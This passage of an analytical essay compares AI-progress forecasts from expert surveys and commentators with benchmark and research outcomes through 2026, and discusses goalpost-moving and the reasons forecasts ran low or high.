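Surveys are better evidence than individual forecasts like these, which are easy to pick after the event. A survey's organisers fix the questions first and keep all the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a 2022 study of 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests). The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold at the IMO by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four, the superforecasters gave what happened a 9.7 per cent chance on average, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

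The same improvement in language models lay behind all four surprises, so although they were in the same direction, they are less damning than four independent mistakes would be. The forecasters were far too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They evidently didn't distrust new technology in general, though they might still have distrusted machines that reason in particular.

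The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked experts how well AI would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

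The prediction missed by a wide margin, but the test had only 15 problems, so 14 per cent is about two of them and 33 per cent is five. At the time of the survey, the best four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those that some model could already solve. The organisers of LiveCodeBench Pro also change the problems regularly, and later sets may be harder.

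A survey of people who were more optimistic about AI had a better result. At the end of 2024, 421 people, many of them at the start of careers in AI, forecast several measures for the end of 2025. These are the median forecasts and the outcomes, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
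| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Ordinary computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Half of these people expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, yet they predicted barely half the actual revenue. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold. Flaws in the test may partly explain the one overestimate in the table. In early 2026 OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems and found that at least 59 per cent had tests that would reject correct solutions. Those flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the whole test, so a score of 88 per cent may have been nearly impossible for a model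 that hadn't seen the expected answers.

### FrontierMath and research mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original math problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve and have answers a computer can check. When Epoch introduced it in November 2024, Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest problems and expected AI to be unable to solve them for at least several years, partly because almost nothing had been written on such narrow topics for a model to learn from.

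In July 2025 Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. The tests differed slightly because Epoch corrected errors across the collection in June 2026 and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, but removing seven problems can't account for a rise of that size. The "several years" that Tao predicted turned out to be less than two.

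Solving a problem that someone has already solved is not research. In July 2025, Davis and Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that "world-class" AI mathematicians would exist within a year. In their view, an AI system had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, in 1996. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold* (Marcus, 2025), they also argued that olympiad skills are far from the most important ones in research. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Willison (2025), listed long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data as likely obstacles, but added that some of them might be solved soon or might already have been.

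The evidence from the following summer was mixed. In June 2026 the best model solved six of ten new research problems in a test called First Proof, and Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that this fell short of top mathematicians. Five weeks later, an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had doubted in 2025 that olympiad success would lead directly to progress in research, told Fortune (2026), "It is a big day." Schmidt's forecast was probably somewhat early, because a world-class mathematician also chooses which questions to ask and builds theories, but it was closer to the truth than "pure fantasy" was.

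### Did the sceptics move the goalposts?

Aaronson relies on memory when he complains that sceptics belittle each achievement after the event, but we can check some cases against the forecasts, and the case of Go supports him. In 1997 the reporter who interviewed Hut wrote that a computer's victory over a Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. Few people drew that conclusion when AlphaGo won in 2016. They had a good reason, since AlphaGo could only play Go, but nobody had said beforehand that the program would need to do anything else.

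Hofstadter also gave up chess as a sign of thought, and he was right to. He had believed that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess, and Deep Blue showed this was false. Anyone who kept chess as the test after that would have had to call Deep Blue generally intelligent.

The reaction to the IMO golds was mixed. Scientific American ran an article titled *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far beyond anything it had done. The writer had set out before the contest what it might reveal, so this standard was not invented after the results. Davis, who had bet against a gold medal, joined Marcus in calling the results "awfully impressive" and then discussed research. Davis had given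 his general standard in *What has surprised me in computer technology* (2022), which considered what people in 1980 would have made of programs like GPT-3. He thought they would have been impressed, but that if they had also seen the programs' weird failures, they would have concluded that there was a long way to go.

Nick Drozd, a reader of Aaronson's, remarked that the only places left to put the goalposts are tasks beyond nearly all humans. Most people could not solve any of the problems in First Proof, for example. Comparing a machine with top mathematicians makes sense if the question is whether it can replace them, but it moves the goalposts if the original question was whether machines can reason as well as people in general.

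Another reader, Doug S., gave a smaller example. He had feared the day an AI would beat good players at *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayal. When Aaronson told him one already had, he replied that the humans had kept making the same mistake and could have done much better. Aaronson answered "Coulda, shoulda, woulda", but also suggested a rematch, which is the right way to test such an excuse.

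### Did low forecasts come from thinking humans are special?

Among these forecasters, Dreyfus comes closest to the pedestal view, because he thought that people saw a chessboard in a way that programs did not. But he attributed this to bodily skill, which animals also have, and he mainly criticized one method, programming with explicit rules. Hofstadter believed that a machine could have a mind, but he wrongly expected that it would need one to play chess.

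The others fit the pedestal view even less well. Coulom spent years building Go programs. Tao has suggested a Copernican view of the mind. Yudkowsky and Christiano have both warned that machines may come to surpass us, and Yudkowsky co-wrote the book that *If Anyone Builds It* accompanies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Someone who thought only humans could have mathematical insight would be unlikely to give that estimate. Yann LeCun doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, but he also denies that human intelligence is general.

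The usual reasons for underestimating progress were more ordinary. Coulom and the revenue forecasters expected the recent trend to continue, but it sped up. Some of those who underestimated the cybersecurity scores didn't use the trend. They thought the test looked hard, or that companies would hesitate to publish a high score because it might alarm people. Litt and Marcus doubted that a method that worked on short problems would work on long ones.

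This does not rule out the pedestal view as a cause of low forecasts, because its firmest supporters rarely appear in such a record. Someone who thinks that no machine will ever understand anything has no date to give, and a prediction of "never" can't be scored unless it fails. People may also give respectable reasons for a conclusion they reached from other motives, as Turing suspected. The most we can say is that a belief in human specialness isn't needed to explain why these forecasts were low, since people who openly reject that belief made the same mistake.

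### Did high forecasts come from reductionism?

Simon and Minsky believed that thinking was a kind of computation, and this probably made them more confident. But the belief doesn't imply a particular date. Turing shared it, and in a BBC discussion in 1952 he said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance in his game with no questions barred. His forecast and Simon's differed by a factor of about five.

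Simon and Minsky based their short timescales on early successes. They assumed that the remaining problems resembled the ones they had solved, and they could not have known how much computing the harder ones would take. Hinton reduced a job to one of its tasks, a mistake that someone who believed in an immaterial soul could also have made. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues relied on trends, as Coulom had, but expected the trends to accelerate more than they did. Schmidt and Zuckerberg have worked for companies that sell AI or invest heavily in it, which gives them another reason to expect fast progress.

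The high forecasts are better evidence that forecasters overlook costs than that they are reductionist. *Hurtling through 2026* gives a small example. In January its author thought there was an 80 per cent chance that an AI could organise a child's birthday party for about twenty guests by the end of the year, including the invitations, the cake and the piñata. By August every component seemed to exist, but there was no clear case of an agent doing the whole job. The author suspected that it might be possible only for someone willing to spend more on setting up and running the agent than the party is worth.

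### Famous cases and fair samples

People remember Simon's ten-year forecast and Hinton's forecast about radiologists because they were confident, quotable and wrong. Lists of failed predictions, whether by AI's enthusiasts or its critics, don't show how often such people are right. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the decade in which they were made. They also found no clear difference between the forecasts of experts and non-experts.

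Surveys are also biased, because they ask about things that are easy to measure. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for machines as well. Of its author's ten forecasts, the ones about mathematics came true well ahead of schedule, but in August machines were still far from being able to plan a wedding for a hundred guests. The same forecasters would look too cautious in a survey limited to mathematics and programming, and might look too bold in one limited to weddings and radiology departments.
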